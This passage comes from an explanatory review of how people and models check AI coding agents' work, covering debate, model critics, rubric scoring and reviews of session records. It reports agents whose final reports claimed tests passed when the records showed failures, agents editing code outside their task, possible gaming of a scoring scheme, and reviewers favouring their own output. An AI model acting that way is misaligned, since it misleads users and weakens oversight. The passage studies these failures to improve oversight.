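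The summaries were fairly simple, and noticing that something is missing from one takes less expertise than finding a subtle bug. Recchia and colleagues also argue that most later studies measured only whether a judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real fault. A judge who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason may do worse on the next one. To address this, the researchers assembled five sets of difficult questions, in areas such as medicine and coding, with answers whose errors experts had marked. Models varied widely in how well they criticised these answers, and on some sets experts did better than the best model.

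Debate is another form of scalable oversight. Two models argue before a less capable judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Debate has helped judges in several experiments, but Recchia and colleagues point out that a model may have good grounds for an answer and be unable to put them into words. Training it to win debates could then teach it to pick an answer that is easier to defend. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to give solutions that a weaker model could check. On school mathematics, this made the explanations easier to follow but slightly reduced accuracy. This training might also help with the unreadable programs that misled the students.

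The BOBA experiments tested how well current models can critique finished code. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 pairs of implementations. Each pair had one correct and one wrong implementation, written by the same author for the same request. The models saw the two implementations separately and could write and run tests. On average, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

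Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. They also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', although the reviews were anonymous. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting the correct version and rejecting the wrong one in 19% of pairs. Its own tests distinguished the two versions in only 13% of pairs, so some of its correct verdicts had no test demonstrating the difference.

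Suppose a developer relies on one of these models to review 100 changes from an agent, five of which are wrong. At the measured rates, Opus 5.5 would reject about one of the five wrong changes and about seven of the 95 correct ones, so the developer would miss most of the errors. GPT-6 Astra would reject about three of the wrong changes and about 55 of the correct ones. The developer would then have to investigate about 58 rejections to find three errors, and might soon stop reading them.

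Real reviews would probably go better than those in the experiment. The wrong implementations had all passed their authors' own checks, and the correct ones were for requests that the same model had failed on another attempt, so both were harder to judge than ordinary code. The experiment also didn't include a human working with the model's review. A good critique can direct a developer to a line they can judge, even if the model's verdict is wrong.

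Model reviewers may also do better with more evidence and more careful instructions. Shi, Jie and colleagues (*Trace2Eval*, 2026) had models score software on 11 qualities, using evidence from reading and running the code. The models' scores did not match people's well enough at first, so the researchers refined the instructions over several rounds. The models then agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another on several qualities. When coding agents revised their work using this kind of feedback, their scores rose by about ten points on average. But the same scoring scheme produced both the feedback and the new scores, so agents may have gained partly by attending to whatever the scheme measures.

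### What each kind of check can miss

A person can try to bridge the gulf of evaluation by reading the code, running it, inspecting the steps the agent took, or relying on another model. The last column of the table applies each method to the lkml request, in which the agent added the right function but broke an older format.

| Method | What it can miss | In the lkml request |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Faults in code that the reader cannot follow, and problems that appear only in use | A reader would see an unrequested colon, but might not know it was wrong |
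| Running it | Cases that nobody tries, and changes with no visible effect yet | The new function works; only trying the older one again reveals the fault |
| Inspecting the agent's steps | Mistakes that the agent made without any sign of trouble | The record shows the agent deciding to edit something outside its task |
| Relying on another model | Errors that the model also fails to recognise | The reviewer might accept the change because the visible tests pass |

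Shi and colleagues judged seven of their 11 qualities from the code and the other four from running the software. An app may contain working code for every operation but lack the buttons a person needs to use it, and testing each component would not reveal this. But running the software would not have revealed Colban's extra library until it caused a conflict. A machine-checked proof can cover every permitted input, but only for properties someone has specified.

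The agent's steps can reveal problems that are not visible in the finished code, just as the turned control wheel on China Airlines Flight 006 was an early sign of trouble. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had models review complete records of coding sessions, including every command and message. In seven of 32 reviews of one agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models criticised unreliable checking or reporting, including final reports that said tests had passed after the record showed failures. A user who read only those final reports would not have known about the failures.

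The researchers used models to read these records because they are long. Podivilov and colleagues, who work for a company that makes a coding assistant, compared the models' judgements with people's only in small, informal trials. They had the impression that the models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, partly because people found the work exhausting.
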